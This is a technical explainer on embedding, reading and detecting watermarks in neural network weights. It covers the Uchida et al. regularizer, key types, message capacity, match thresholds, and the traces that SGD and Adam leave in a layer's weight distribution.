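# Detecting and overwriting watermarks in neural network weights

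## How a watermark is written into weights and read back

A neural network watermark is a string of bits that the owner hides in the network to recognise copies later. The owner can hide it in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large network has many more weights than its task needs, and many different settings work about equally well, so the owner can steer training towards a setting that also encodes the bits. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea, and most later schemes that mark weights start from its method.

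Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, treat a trained model as property worth protecting because training takes large and often proprietary datasets, heavy computation and expert labour. An owner who licenses a model can also put a different message into each licensee's copy, so that a leaked copy points to whoever leaked it. Uchida and colleagues already had this use in mind, and *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) presents a similar scheme for large language models. Disputes also arise over where a model came from. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, an independent developer found the connection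 within hours. A watermark in Kimi's weights could settle such a question if someone were able to inspect the weights of Cursor's copy.

There are two ways to check a watermark. In a black-box check, the owner sends the model secret trigger inputs and looks for a prearranged response. A white-box check needs the model itself. A black-box check works on a remote service, but *MeMark* (2026) notes that a thief who reuses the body of a network and replaces its output layers also removes the prearranged response. Evidence deeper in the weights can survive this, but reading it requires access to the model. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* that their method cannot expose a stolen model running on somebody else's server.

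A weight watermark also protects only against people who take the weights. It cannot expose a copy made by distillation, which trains a new network on the outputs of an old one without using its weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nagai and colleagues tested distillation on a small scale by training a fresh network of the same design on the answers of a watermarked one. The new network did the task nearly as well (8.40% test error against 8.05%), but its bit error rate, the share of watermark bits read back wrongly, was 54%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so nothing of the watermark was left.

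When the owner finds a suspect copy, they usually give a secret key to a third-party judge, who applies it to the suspect weights and checks whether the owner's message appears (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*). The judge must also know which layer carries the watermark, called the host layer, and the weights must still be in the order that the extraction procedure requires. An attacker can break this order by inserting dummy neurons, which leave the network's outputs unchanged. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) could reverse such edits in all their tests.

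### From weights to bits

Uchida and colleagues worked with convolutional image classifiers. A convolutional layer has L filters, each a small block of weights that slides across the layer's input and responds to one pattern. Each filter has S × S × D weights, where S is its width and height and D is the number of input channels.

The first step in reading the watermark is to average the host layer's L filters at each position, which gives a vector w of M = S × S × D values. In the main experiment, the host layer has 64 filters of size 3 × 3 × 64, or 36,864 weights, so M is 576.

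Anyone can shuffle a layer's filters and rearrange the next layer to match without changing the network's behavior. Averaging over the filters keeps this shuffle from changing w, because a mean does not depend on the order of its inputs. The protection is partial, because shuffling the *previous* layer's filters reorders the D channels and therefore the entries of w. Jiang and colleagues are concerned with this kind of dependence on order.

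Next comes the key, a secret matrix X with one row for each of the T bits of the watermark and one column for each of the M values. The reader multiplies each row with w, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Only the sign of the sum, or projection, counts:

bit j = 1 if X_j1·w_1 + X_j2·w_2 + … + X_jM·w_M ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Any matrix of the right shape can serve as a key. Uchida and colleagues compared three designs. A *direct* key has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so each bit is the sign of one averaged weight. A *diff* key has one 1 and one −1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so each bit records which of two averaged weights is larger. A *random* key has entries drawn from the standard normal distribution, so each bit depends on all M averaged weights.

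### The embedding regularizer

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. To write a watermark, Uchida and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ·E_R(w)

E₀ is the ordinary loss. E_R is the embedding regularizer, and λ, the embedding strength, sets how much it weighs against the task. The regularizer is a binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification:

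E_R(w) = −Σ_j [ b_j·log(y_j) + (1 − b_j)·log(1 − y_j) ], with y_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_i X_ji·w_i))

Here b_j is the bit the owner wants at position j. The sigmoid function maps the projection to a value y_j between 0 and 1. A large positive projection gives a y_j near 1 and a large negative one gives a y_j near 0, so the penalty is small when every projection is strongly positive where the bit is 1 and strongly negative where it is 0. The formula is the same as for a one-layer classifier, but a classifier normally learns its coefficients from fixed data, whereas here the coefficients (the key) are fixed and training changes the "data" (the weights).

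Training changes the weights step by step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For the embedding regularizer the gradient is short:

∂E_R/∂w = Σ_j (y_j − b_j)·X_j

where X_j is row j of the key. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020), in *Adam and the Ants*, give the same expression for the case where all bits are 1. Each bit pushes w along its own row, and the push is as strong as the gap between y_j and the bit. It is one half when the projection is zero, and it fades once the projection has moved well to the correct side. It never vanishes entirely. Each of the L weights behind an averaged value gets an equal share, 1/L, of the push on that value.

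For example, let the averaged weights be w = (0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3), let the message be 1 0, and let the key have the rows (1, −0.5, 0.5, −1) and (0.5, −1, 1, 0.5). The first projection is 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.35, which reads as 0 instead of the correct 1. The second is −0.10, which correctly reads as 0. One error in two bits is a bit error rate of 50%, about what an unmarked network should give.

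The sigmoid turns the projections into y = (0.41, 0.48), so the gaps to the desired bits are −0.59 and +0.48. Multiplying each gap with its row and adding gives the gradient (−0.35, −0.18, 0.18, 0.82). With a step size of 0.5, and leaving out the ordinary loss, the weights move like this:

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (0.10, 0.20, −0.10, 0.30) | (0.27, 0.29, −0.19, −0.11) |
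| Projection for the first bit | −0.35, reads 0 (wrong) | 0.15, reads 1 (right) |
| Projection for the second bit | −0.10, reads 0 (right) | −0.40, reads 0 (right) |
| E_R | 1.53 | 1.14 |

The two bits interfere slightly because their rows of the key overlap. On its own, the first bit's push would have raised its projection by 0.73, but the second bit's push reduced that gain by 0.24. This interference is harmless with two bits but becomes the main constraint as the message grows.

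Steps in actual training are much smaller. Uchida and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and started with a learning rate (the step size of training) of 0.1, so each update initially multiplies the embedding gradient by 0.001, before the division among the filters. Training makes up for this with about 156,000 updates, during which the ordinary loss also changes the same weights.

### A 256-bit watermark in an image classifier

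For the main experiment, Uchida and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. They wrote 256 bits, all of them 1, into one layer near the input. With a random key, an all-ones message is as hard a test as any other, since flipping a bit amounts to flipping the signs in its row of the key.

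With a random key, the marked network misclassified 7.97% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network trained the same way. That is a difference of seven images, so the watermark had no detectable effect on accuracy in this experiment. All 256 bits were read back correctly. This was also true of direct and diff keys, but they gave somewhat higher test errors (8.21% and 8.37%) and left an embedding loss more than a hundred times that of the random key. Forcing a bit into one or two averaged weights requires large changes to those weights, while a random key needs only a slight shift in all of them. For that reason, and because they saw no clear change in the histogram of the weights, Uchida and colleagues used random keys from then on, as did most of their successors. In *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) dispute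 the claim about the histogram.

An owner can also watermark a network that is already trained. Uchida and colleagues did this by switching on the regularizer during fine-tuning, a further round of training on the same or a new task. A network trained and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 ended at 7.70% test error with the watermark and 7.66% without. For a network first trained on a different set of images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the figures were 7.94% and 7.93%. Fine-tuning is also the practical way to embed a different message for each licensee, because it avoids repeating the whole training for every customer.

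Some further training on the task seems necessary. Uchida and colleagues tried editing the finished weights directly, penalizing large changes from the original values but ignoring the task loss. At λ = 1 the bit error rate was 32.4%. At λ = 10 every bit was correct, but the test error had risen from 8.04% to 10.57%.

The embedded watermark survived further training and the deletion of small weights. After a second round of training without the regularizer, the bit error rate was still zero, even when that round used different pictures. It was also zero after Uchida and colleagues deleted the smallest 65% of the host layer's weights, and at 80% only two of the 256 bits were wrong. Neither treatment was aimed at the watermark. Deliberately overwriting it by embedding a second watermark with another key caused bit errors in the 2017 experiments.

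### How long the message can be

Uchida and colleagues advise keeping the number of bits, T, below the number of averaged weights, M. Nagai and colleagues tested messages of up to 2,048 bits in three layers of different sizes. They read every message back without an error, except for the 2,048-bit one in the smallest layer, where the bit error rate was 28%. The table gives the test error of each marked network.

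| Host layer | T = 256 | T = 512 | T = 1,024 | T = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 576 | 7.97% | 8.47% | 8.43% | 8.17% |
| M = 1,152 | 7.98% | 8.22% | 8.12% | 8.93% |
| M = 2,304 | 7.92% | 7.84% | 7.84% | 7.75% |

A layer can hold more bits than the advice suggests. The smallest layer stored 1,024 bits without an error, nearly twice its M, and failed only at 2,048. This is possible because each bit only requires w to lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for random planes, a point satisfying all T requirements almost always exists when T is well below 2M and almost never exists when T is well above it. For the smallest layer, 2M is 1,152, which falls between the last success and the failure. For the middle layer, 2M is 2,304, and 2,048 bits still fit.

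A watermark that fits can still be fragile. When T is below M, the owner can give every projection any value, including one far from zero. Between M and 2M, all the signs can still be right, but the projections constrain one another and some have to stay close to zero, where a small disturbance flips their signs. The effect of this constraint shows in the smallest layer, where the embedding loss was 0.0008 at 512 bits and 0.067 at 1,024. An owner who expects the weights to change after release has good reason to keep T well below M.

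Li, Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter notion of capacity, which counts the bits that get through after an attack. They allow the attacker any change that costs the model no more than a fixed amount of performance, and take ε, the worst bit error rate such a change can cause. The capacity is then at most

T·(1 − H(ε)), with H(ε) = −ε·log₂(ε) − (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε)

A 256-bit message with a worst-case error rate of 10% can carry at most about 136 bits of information, and at 50% it carries none. An owner can therefore store a short identity in a longer message, repeating or encoding it so that scattered errors do no harm, but the extra length adds to the crowding described above.

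### How many bits must match

The extraction procedure always returns T bits, even from an unmarked network. When Uchida and colleagues applied their key to an unmarked network, 136 of the 256 bits (53.1%) disagreed with the message. The evidence for a watermark is therefore how far the number of matching bits exceeds the number expected by chance.

With a random key, luck has an exact form. If the owner drew the key without regard to the suspect weights, each projection is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of the others, and each bit matches with probability one half. The chance of k or more matches among T bits is the tail of a binomial distribution:

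P(at least k matches) = 2^(−T) · Σ_{i=k..T} C(T, i)

where C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of T. A direct key offers no such guarantee, since it reads the signs of single averaged weights, and those may lean one way in any network.

Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, use this sum to set the match threshold for NeuralMark, a later scheme. They require 88.28% of 256 bits to match and state that the probability of this happening by chance is below 2^−128, a customary level of security in cryptography. The threshold is slightly too low for that claim, because 88.28% is 226 bits, and the sum for 226 is about 2^−126, nearly four times the stated limit. The lowest count that meets the limit is 227, or 88.67%, at about 2^−129. The difference has no practical importance, but an evaluator who wants to quote 2^−128 should require at least 227 matches, which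 is a bit error rate of at most 11.3%.

A match count far below the threshold can still be strong evidence. The directly edited network with a bit error rate of 32.4% had 173 matching bits, well short of the threshold, but chance alone would produce 173 or more only about once in a hundred million readings. That may be persuasive enough if the owner has a single key, fixed in advance, and checks a single suspect layer. Anyone who tries many keys or layers has to multiply the probability by the number of attempts, and a threshold as strict as 2^−128 allows for an enormous number of them.

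Anyone who has a network's weights can adjust a key until it reads out any message with no errors, so the probability calculation holds only if the claimant can prove they chose the key before seeing the weights. A threshold of 2^−128 for a chance match also requires a message of at least 128 bits, because all T bits match by chance with probability 2^−T. A message of exactly 128 bits meets the threshold only if every bit survives.

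## What embedding does to the weights

Uchida and colleagues compared histograms of the host layer's individual weights with and without a random-key watermark. The key acts on the averages over the filters, so those are a better place to look for the watermark's effect. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González derived from the loss how far each weight moves during embedding, which depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the step separately for every weight.

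Their test network was FFDNet, which removes noise from photographs. They trained it without a watermark and then fine-tuned it with the embedding regularizer to write 256 ones into the second of its 12 convolutional layers. That layer has L = 96 filters and M = 864 averaged values, so N = L·M = 82,944 weights. Each run stopped as soon as all 256 bits could be read correctly.

### The sum of the key's rows

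Before embedding, the projections are close to zero, so the gap between y_j and the desired bit is about one half for every bit. All rows of the key therefore push equally hard, and gradient descent moves the averaged weights along

s = Σ_j ±X_j, with plus for a 1 and minus for a 0

For a message of all ones, s is the sum of the rows. In the earlier example with four weights and the message 1 0, s is the first row minus the second, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5). Half of s is (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75), close to the actual push of (0.35, 0.18, −0.18, −0.82). The two differ because the projections in the example did not start at exactly zero.

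Each individual weight gets 1/L of this push. With learning rate μ, k steps therefore shift every weight at position i by about

Δ_i = λkμ · s_i / (2L)

This assumes that the weights move at a steady speed. To check the assumption, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González fitted a straight line to each weight's path. With orthogonal keys, the correlation between the line and the path was above 0.9975 for 95% of the weights.

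An orthogonal key is a random key whose rows the owner has replaced with perpendicular rows of length 1. The bits then no longer interfere with one another, which makes the size of the shift easy to calculate. The squared length of s is T, because s is a sum of T perpendicular rows of length 1. Spread over M entries, this gives an average square of T/M. The variance that embedding adds to the weights is then

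(λkμ)²/(4L²) · T/M = (λkμ)²/4 · T/(L·N)

The added variance is proportional to the message length T and grows with the square of the number of steps. The attack in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* uses this kind of dependence on T to estimate the message length from the weights.

Ordinary random keys are harder to analyse, and Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González left that case open for SGD. Their rows overlap, and their entries have variance 1 instead of 1/M, so the entries are about 29 times larger in this layer. The same λ therefore pushes the weights much harder with a random key than with an orthogonal one.

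### A doubtful sign in the correction

The formula above ignores that the push weakens as the projections grow. For a small projection p, the gap shrinks from 1/2 to about 1/2 − p/4. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González include this effect by multiplying the shift by

1 − A/(4L − A), where A = λkμ

The minus sign in the denominator appears to be a slip. With orthogonal keys, and neglecting the starting values, all projections grow together. One step raises p by λμ/L times the gap. If all k steps had the gap that remains at the end, as the steady-speed assumption implies, then

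p = (A/L) · (1/2 − p/4), which gives p = 2A/(4L + A)

Without the weakening, p would be A/(2L). The ratio of p to that value is 4L/(4L + A), or 1 − A/(4L + A). The printed version has 4L − A in the denominator, which makes no sense for long runs because the shift falls to zero at A = 2L and the formula divides by zero at A = 4L. With the plus sign, p levels off at 2, where the approximate gap 1/2 − p/4 reaches zero.

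The choice between the printed and corrected formulas hardly matters in the FFDNet experiment. With A = 1.97 and 4L = 384, they give reductions in the shift of 0.516% and 0.510%, respectively. Both overstate the reduction because they apply the weakest push of the run to every step. Summing over the individual steps gives about 0.26%.

More seriously, the whole calculation requires projections well below 1, which is realistic for a short fine-tuning run with a tiny learning rate and an orthogonal key. Uchida and colleagues trained from scratch with a random key, a far higher learning rate, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Their projections grew far beyond this range, so the formula cannot be used to predict the variance of their networks.

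### The FFDNet case in numbers

For the SGD run with an orthogonal key, λ was 20, the learning rate was 10^−6 and embedding took 98,510 steps. The added variance follows from these values:

- (λkμ)²/4 = 1.97²/4 = 0.970
- T/(L·N) = 256/(96 × 82,944) = 3.215 × 10^−5
- Their product is 3.12 × 10^−5, or 3.09 × 10^−5 with the correction.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González predicted a total variance of 1.193 × 10^−3 after embedding and measured 1.192 × 10^−3. The unmarked weights account for about 1.162 × 10^−3 of the predicted total, or 97%, so the close match of the totals is a weak test of the predicted increase. Relative to that increase alone, the error is about 3%, which is still good. Adding the two variances is justified because the correlation between the original weights and their shifts was only 0.00025.

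The layer's standard deviation rises from about 0.0341 to 0.0345, or 1.3%. This change is too small to notice in a histogram, and an outsider who has never seen the unmarked layer can't know that its standard deviation was originally 0.0341. For this kind of key and optimizer, then, the theory predicts that Uchida and colleagues would see no change in individual weights, as they reported.

The same reasoning explains why the direct keys used by Uchida and colleagues did leave a visible trace. With a direct key, s is zero at most positions, so the whole push falls on the few averaged weights that carry bits. The histogram showed a peak near 2, far from where the layer's weights normally lie.

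### The same shift in every filter

The shift Δ_i depends on the position i but not on the filter, so all 96 weights at the same position move by the same amount, apart from changes due to the ordinary loss. Averaging over the filters therefore preserves the shift, while the original weights, which differ from filter to filter, largely cancel out.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González do not report the variance of the filter average, but their figures are enough to calculate it. If the filters are uncorrelated, averaging 96 of them divides the original variance by 96, to 1.21 × 10^−5. The added variance stays at 3.09 × 10^−5, so it now makes up the larger part of the total.

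| | Individual weights | Filter average, if filters are uncorrelated | Filter average, with estimated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance before | 1.162 × 10^−3 | 1.21 × 10^−5 | 1.44 × 10^−5 |
| Added by embedding | 3.09 × 10^−5 | 3.09 × 10^−5 | 3.09 × 10^−5 |
| Variance after | 1.193 × 10^−3 | 4.30 × 10^−5 | 4.53 × 10^−5 |
| Rise in standard deviation | 1.3% | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |

The last column replaces the assumption about the filters with an estimate from published data. To justify neglecting the original weights, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González compared the neglected part of the gradient with the whole. For orthogonal keys under Adam, the squared error was 3.61 × 10^−6 of the total. In their equations, this error is one quarter of the mean squared projection before embedding, so that projection must have been about 1.44 × 10^−5. Since the rows of the key are random directions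 of length 1, the mean squared projection also estimates the mean square of the averaged weights.

The result is 19% above the value for uncorrelated filters. With 256 projections, the estimate has a sampling error of about 7%, so some of the excess may be chance. If all of it is real, the average correlation between two filters is about 0.002. The assumption that filters are uncorrelated holds well in this layer, and the standard deviation of the filter average rises by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 1.9.

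The length of the run provides a second check. By the formula, embedding raised every projection by about 0.0102. The starting projections had a standard deviation of about 0.0038, the square root of 1.44 × 10^−5. The lowest of 256 random values from a bell curve typically lies about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, or about −0.0107 here. A run that stops when the last projection turns positive should therefore raise the projections by about 0.0107, close to the 0.0102 from the formula.

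This also shows what determines the size of the trace. If the owner raises each projection by z times the standard deviation of the averaged weights, the standard deviation of the filter average grows by a factor of

√(1 + z²·T/M)

With orthogonal keys and plain gradient descent, the rise in the standard deviation of the filter average does not depend on the embedding strength λ, the learning rate or the number of filters. A smaller λ only makes the run longer, because the last bit's projection still has to cross zero. A shorter message does reduce the rise. With 64 bits in the same layer, it would be about 19% instead of 80%. But a run that stops at the first correct reading leaves some bits fragile, with projections barely above zero. If the owner trained until the projections had moved twice as far, the standard deviation would be about three times its original value.

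An outsider does not have the unmarked model, but can compare the filter average with the individual weights of the same layer. If the filters are uncorrelated, the variance of the average times the number of filters should roughly equal the variance of the individual weights. The ratio of the first quantity to the second would be about 1.2 for the unmarked FFDNet layer and 3.6 for the marked one.

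This comparison fails when filters resemble one another. An average correlation of only 0.05 between 96 filters would give an unmarked layer a ratio of 5.75, higher than that of the marked FFDNet layer. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence that filter similarity increases with depth in ResNet34, an image classifier. Different channels in layer 7 responded to diverse patterns in a picture, while those in layer 33 responded mostly to the same regions. Similar responses do not translate directly into correlated weights, but a high ratio in a late layer is still weak evidence of a watermark unless comparable unmarked networks have a low one.

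### Adam and the two spikes

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One is of the gradient, over roughly the last ten steps at the usual settings, and the other is of the squared gradient, over roughly the last thousand. The step is

μ · (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient has a constant value g, the step is μ·g/|g|, which is μ times the sign of g. The size of the gradient cancels out, and so does λ when the embedding regularizer acts alone.

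In the example with four weights, plain gradient descent moves the last weight more than four times as far as the second. Adam's first step moves all four by the same distance, the first two up and the last two down.

Over k steps, each weight in the host layer therefore moves by about kμ, in the direction given by the sign of s_i. A random key makes s_i positive for about half of the positions and negative for the rest, so a histogram of the shifts has two spikes, at +kμ and −kμ. Under plain gradient descent, the shifts follow the values of s_i, which form a bell curve, and the weights spread out only slightly. In FFDNet, most weights were close to zero before embedding, so when Adam moved them by equal distances, they gathered in two spikes, one on each side of zero, that are easy to see in a histogram of the weights.

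Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González predicted the positions of the spikes and measured them for two kinds of key at two embedding strengths each, always with a learning rate of 10^−6:

| Key and embedding strength | Steps k | kμ | Predicted spikes | Measured spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, λ = 0.05 | 43,590 | 0.0436 | ±0.0424 | ±0.0428 |
| Random, λ = 1 | 32,140 | 0.0321 | ±0.0313 | ±0.0312 |
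| Orthogonal, λ = 0.5 | 27,110 | 0.0271 | ±0.0271 | ±0.0271 |
| Orthogonal, λ = 10 | 57,230 | 0.0572 | ±0.0572 | ±0.0572 |

With random keys, the spikes fall 2% to 3% short of kμ. The projections grow quickly, so the gradient shrinks during the run. The average of the squared gradient covers more past steps than the average of the gradient, so it still includes the larger early values and makes the steps slightly smaller than μ. With orthogonal keys, the projections stay small and this effect is negligible.

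Adam also moves the weights much further than gradient descent. In the SGD run with an orthogonal key, the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.0056, while Adam's spikes at λ = 10 are ten times as far out. If every weight moved as far as the spikes, the layer's standard deviation would nearly double, from 0.034 to 0.067. In the filter average, the shift would be about 15 times the original standard deviation.

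The long distance is probably a side effect of using only signs. Moving along s raises every projection equally when the key is orthogonal, but moving along the signs of s does not. For 256 bits and 864 averaged values, a rough calculation gives an average rise of 1.47 per unit of distance, with a standard deviation of 0.60 between bits. About two of the 256 projections would start out moving in the wrong direction. The run cannot end until they turn around, and meanwhile all the other weights keep moving.

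### How the ordinary task changes the picture

In practice, Adam acts on the sum of the embedding gradient and the gradient of the ordinary loss. The latter has a steady part δ and a random part with variance ν, because each step uses a different batch of training examples. The random part averages out in the numerator of Adam's step but not in the denominator. Without a watermark, a weight therefore moves by about

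kμ · δ/√(δ² + ν)

This is much less than kμ when the noise is large, as it often is in fine-tuning. The embedding gradient has no such noise, since the regularizer uses the whole key at every step. This gradient pushes the weights in nearly the same direction throughout the run.

λ still matters under Adam because it affects how many weights move the full distance. When λ is large, the embedding gradient outweighs the task gradient and its noise, and nearly all weights move that far. When λ is small, many weights follow the task instead, and the histogram of shifts has a central peak between the two spikes. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González found that the histogram of the weights kept roughly its original shape at the smaller strengths of 0.05 and 0.5, but the histogram of the shifts had spikes at every strength they tried. If an owner publishes a network both before and after marking it,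 anyone can subtract the two sets of weights, so the trace will probably be visible even at a small λ.

Theory suggests that the equal distances would persist in longer runs. The embedding regularizer has the form of a classifier's loss, with the rows of the key in the role of the data, so theory about training classifiers applies to it. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that, when a perfect separation exists, Adam tends towards the solution with the largest ℓ∞ margin, which is the largest worst-case projection possible when no weight may exceed a fixed size. Gradient descent tends towards the largest margin for a fixed overall length of the weight vector.

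Limiting the size of each weight favours solutions in which many weights are exactly at the limit. For 256 bits and 864 averaged values, the best solution, if it is unique, has at least 609 values at plus or minus the limit. In this idealised setting, the two spikes would therefore remain however long the owner trained.

The proof leaves out the ordinary loss and the tiny constant in Adam's denominator, and it requires a learning rate that decreases towards zero. Zhang and colleagues note that with the constant included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, but only after the gradients have become extremely small. In their simulations, the theory without the constant predicted Adam's behaviour better.

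The result also depends on how many examples Adam uses per step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that Adam with one example per step can converge to the same solution as gradient descent on some specially constructed datasets. This exception does not cover the usual embedding method, which uses every row of the key in each step, even though it processes the images in batches.

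### Visible changes in other networks

There is some evidence from networks other than FFDNet. Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) report using Adam with a learning rate of 10^−4 in *RIGA*, a later watermarking scheme. When they embedded a watermark without any step to hide it, the histogram of the host layer's weights clearly differed from that of an unmarked network. This fits the sign effect but does not show that it caused the difference, because they did not repeat the embedding with plain gradient descent and their scheme reads the message with a small neural network instead of a key matrix.

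Switching to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) removes the spikes but can reduce quality. Before embedding, FFDNet scored 32.13 decibels on a standard set of test photographs, where higher is better. After embedding with SGD, it scored 31.66 with a random key and 32.03 with an orthogonal one. With Adam, all four runs scored between 32.10 and 32.15. An owner who cares only about task performance would choose Adam, although at λ = 10 it changed the shape of the weight distribution over twenty times as much as SGD did, by the divergence measure of Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González. They remove the spikes while keeping Adam by running it on secretly rotated weights.

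## Testing a model for a hidden watermark

Someone without the key who suspects a watermark has only the network's weights and some idea of what such weights normally look like. Wang and Kerschbaum define covertness through a guessing game. A tester receives a network that is equally likely to be marked or unmarked and guesses which it is. The watermark is covert if no efficient tester does noticeably better than 50%. The outcome depends on what else the tester has, since some tests need only the network, while others need the owner's training data and thousands of networks for comparison.

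### Looking at the histogram

The simplest test is to plot the distribution of the host layer's weights. Uchida and colleagues found that direct keys produced a peak near 2 and diff keys pushed most weights away from zero in both directions. Only random keys caused no clear change. The team judged the plots by eye and left steganalysis, the systematic detection of hidden data, to future work.

*Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* reports the opposite. It finds that the same method changes the weight distribution enough to reveal the watermark, and that this follows mathematically from how the method embeds the bits. In their survey, Li and colleagues explain that embedding increases the variance of the weights. Wang and Kerschbaum later wrote that a tester can detect existing white-box watermarks "simply by visual inspection". *DICTION* (2022), which proposes another watermarking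 scheme, also calls the mark easy to detect, but it cites earlier work for this and so adds no independent evidence.

The figures published in 2017 help to resolve the disagreement. Uchida and colleagues define the embedding loss as a sum over the 256 bits, but the losses they report must be averages per bit. With a direct key, for example, they report a loss of 0.124, which as an average corresponds to a projection of 2.0, where they saw the peak. With a random key, the loss was 0.000476. A correctly read bit with a large projection p has a loss of about e^(−p), so the average projection must have been at least 7.65.

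The survey's argument uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a projection can be for weights of a given size. A row of a random key has a squared length of about M, so a projection p requires the averaged weights to have a root mean square of at least p/M, which here is 7.65/576, or 0.013. This bound proves nothing on its own, because the unmarked weights already exceeded it. Applying the key to an unmarked network gave a loss of 1.066, which corresponds to projections with a standard deviation of about 2 and averaged weights with a root mean square of about 2/√576, or 0.083.

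A stronger bound comes from adding up all the projections. For a message of all ones, their sum equals the product of w with s, the sum of the key's rows, and the squared length of s is about T·M. The same inequality then gives

typical size of w ≥ p·√T / M = 7.65 × 16 / 576 = 0.21

Embedding therefore made the averaged weights at least two and a half times as large as in the unmarked network, if both figures refer to the same layer. This supports the 2019 finding. It is also compatible with the 2017 observation, because the histogram showed individual weights, whose variation between filters can hide the change. Uchida and colleagues give no figure for the variance of the individual weights, so the size of the change in their histogram is unknown.

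### Measuring the distance from an expected distribution

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González replaced visual judgement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x)·log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over the bins of the histogram. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If a tester knows both distributions exactly and wants to decide which one produced a set of weights, each weight drawn from P adds D, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P. With many independent weights, the tester can therefore distinguish P from Q even if the divergence is tiny.

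P is a histogram of the marked layer's weights with 1,000 bins. Q is a smooth curve fitted to the unmarked layer's weights. A raw histogram would not work for Q, because any bin that is empty in the unmarked layer but not in the marked one makes the divergence infinite. The curve's density is proportional to exp(−(|x|/a)^b), where a is the width and b is the shape. A shape of 2 gives the bell curve. The best fit for the unmarked layer was 0.64, which means a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails.

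The unmarked layer diverges from its own curve by 0.0177, which is the baseline for every other figure. Up to about 0.006 of this divergence is noise from spreading 82,944 weights over 1,000 bins.

A tester may be able to guess the shape of the curve but not its width. For this case, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González define a scale-invariant divergence, which is the smallest value of D over all widths a. In effect, the tester stretches the reference curve to fit the suspect layer as well as possible, and the divergence measures only the remaining difference in shape.

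| Optimizer and key | Embedding strength λ | Divergence | Scale-invariant divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, orthogonal | 20 | 0.0238 | 0.0206 |
| SGD, random | 5 | 0.0477 | 0.0468 |
| Adam, orthogonal | 0.5 | 0.0281 | 0.0280 |
| Adam, random | 0.05 | 0.1149 | 0.0879 |
| Adam, random | 1 | 0.2779 | 0.2112 |
| Adam, orthogonal | 10 | 0.8118 | 0.4707 |

The strongest Adam run stands out on both measures. A tester can recognise its two spikes by their shape, without knowing how wide the layer's distribution used to be. However, the weakest Adam run scores lower than SGD with a random key, so the optimizer alone does not determine how visible the watermark is.

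SGD with an orthogonal key adds only 0.006 to the baseline, a third of the mismatch between the unmarked layer and the curve fitted to it. A tester who has the curve but not the original weights can't tell whether an excess this small comes from a watermark or an imperfect fit.

The scale-invariant measure also has a blind spot. In the filter averages, the trace of SGD is almost entirely a change of width, since both the original averages and the shifts roughly follow bell curves. For two bell curves centred on zero whose variances have the ratio r, the divergence is

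D = ½·(r − 1 − ln r)

In the FFDNet layer, the estimated variance of the filter averages rose by a factor of about 3.1, which gives a divergence of 0.50 for each of the 864 values. This is overwhelming evidence for a tester who knows the distribution's original width, but the scale-invariant divergence, which applies when the width is unknown, is close to zero.

### The missing reference

Even a tester who knew the variance that a layer had without its watermark would face sampling error, because the weights of one layer are a finite sample. If they behave like N independent draws from a fixed distribution, the relative standard error of their variance is

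√( (κ − 1) / N )

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the weights divided by the square of their variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, which would give a standard error of 0.5% with 82,944 weights. Heavy tails make the variance harder to estimate because a few large weights dominate it. The curve with shape 0.64 has a kurtosis of about 13, which raises the standard error to 1.2%. In the SGD run with an orthogonal key, the variance of the individual weights rose by 2.6%, which is only about two standard errors.

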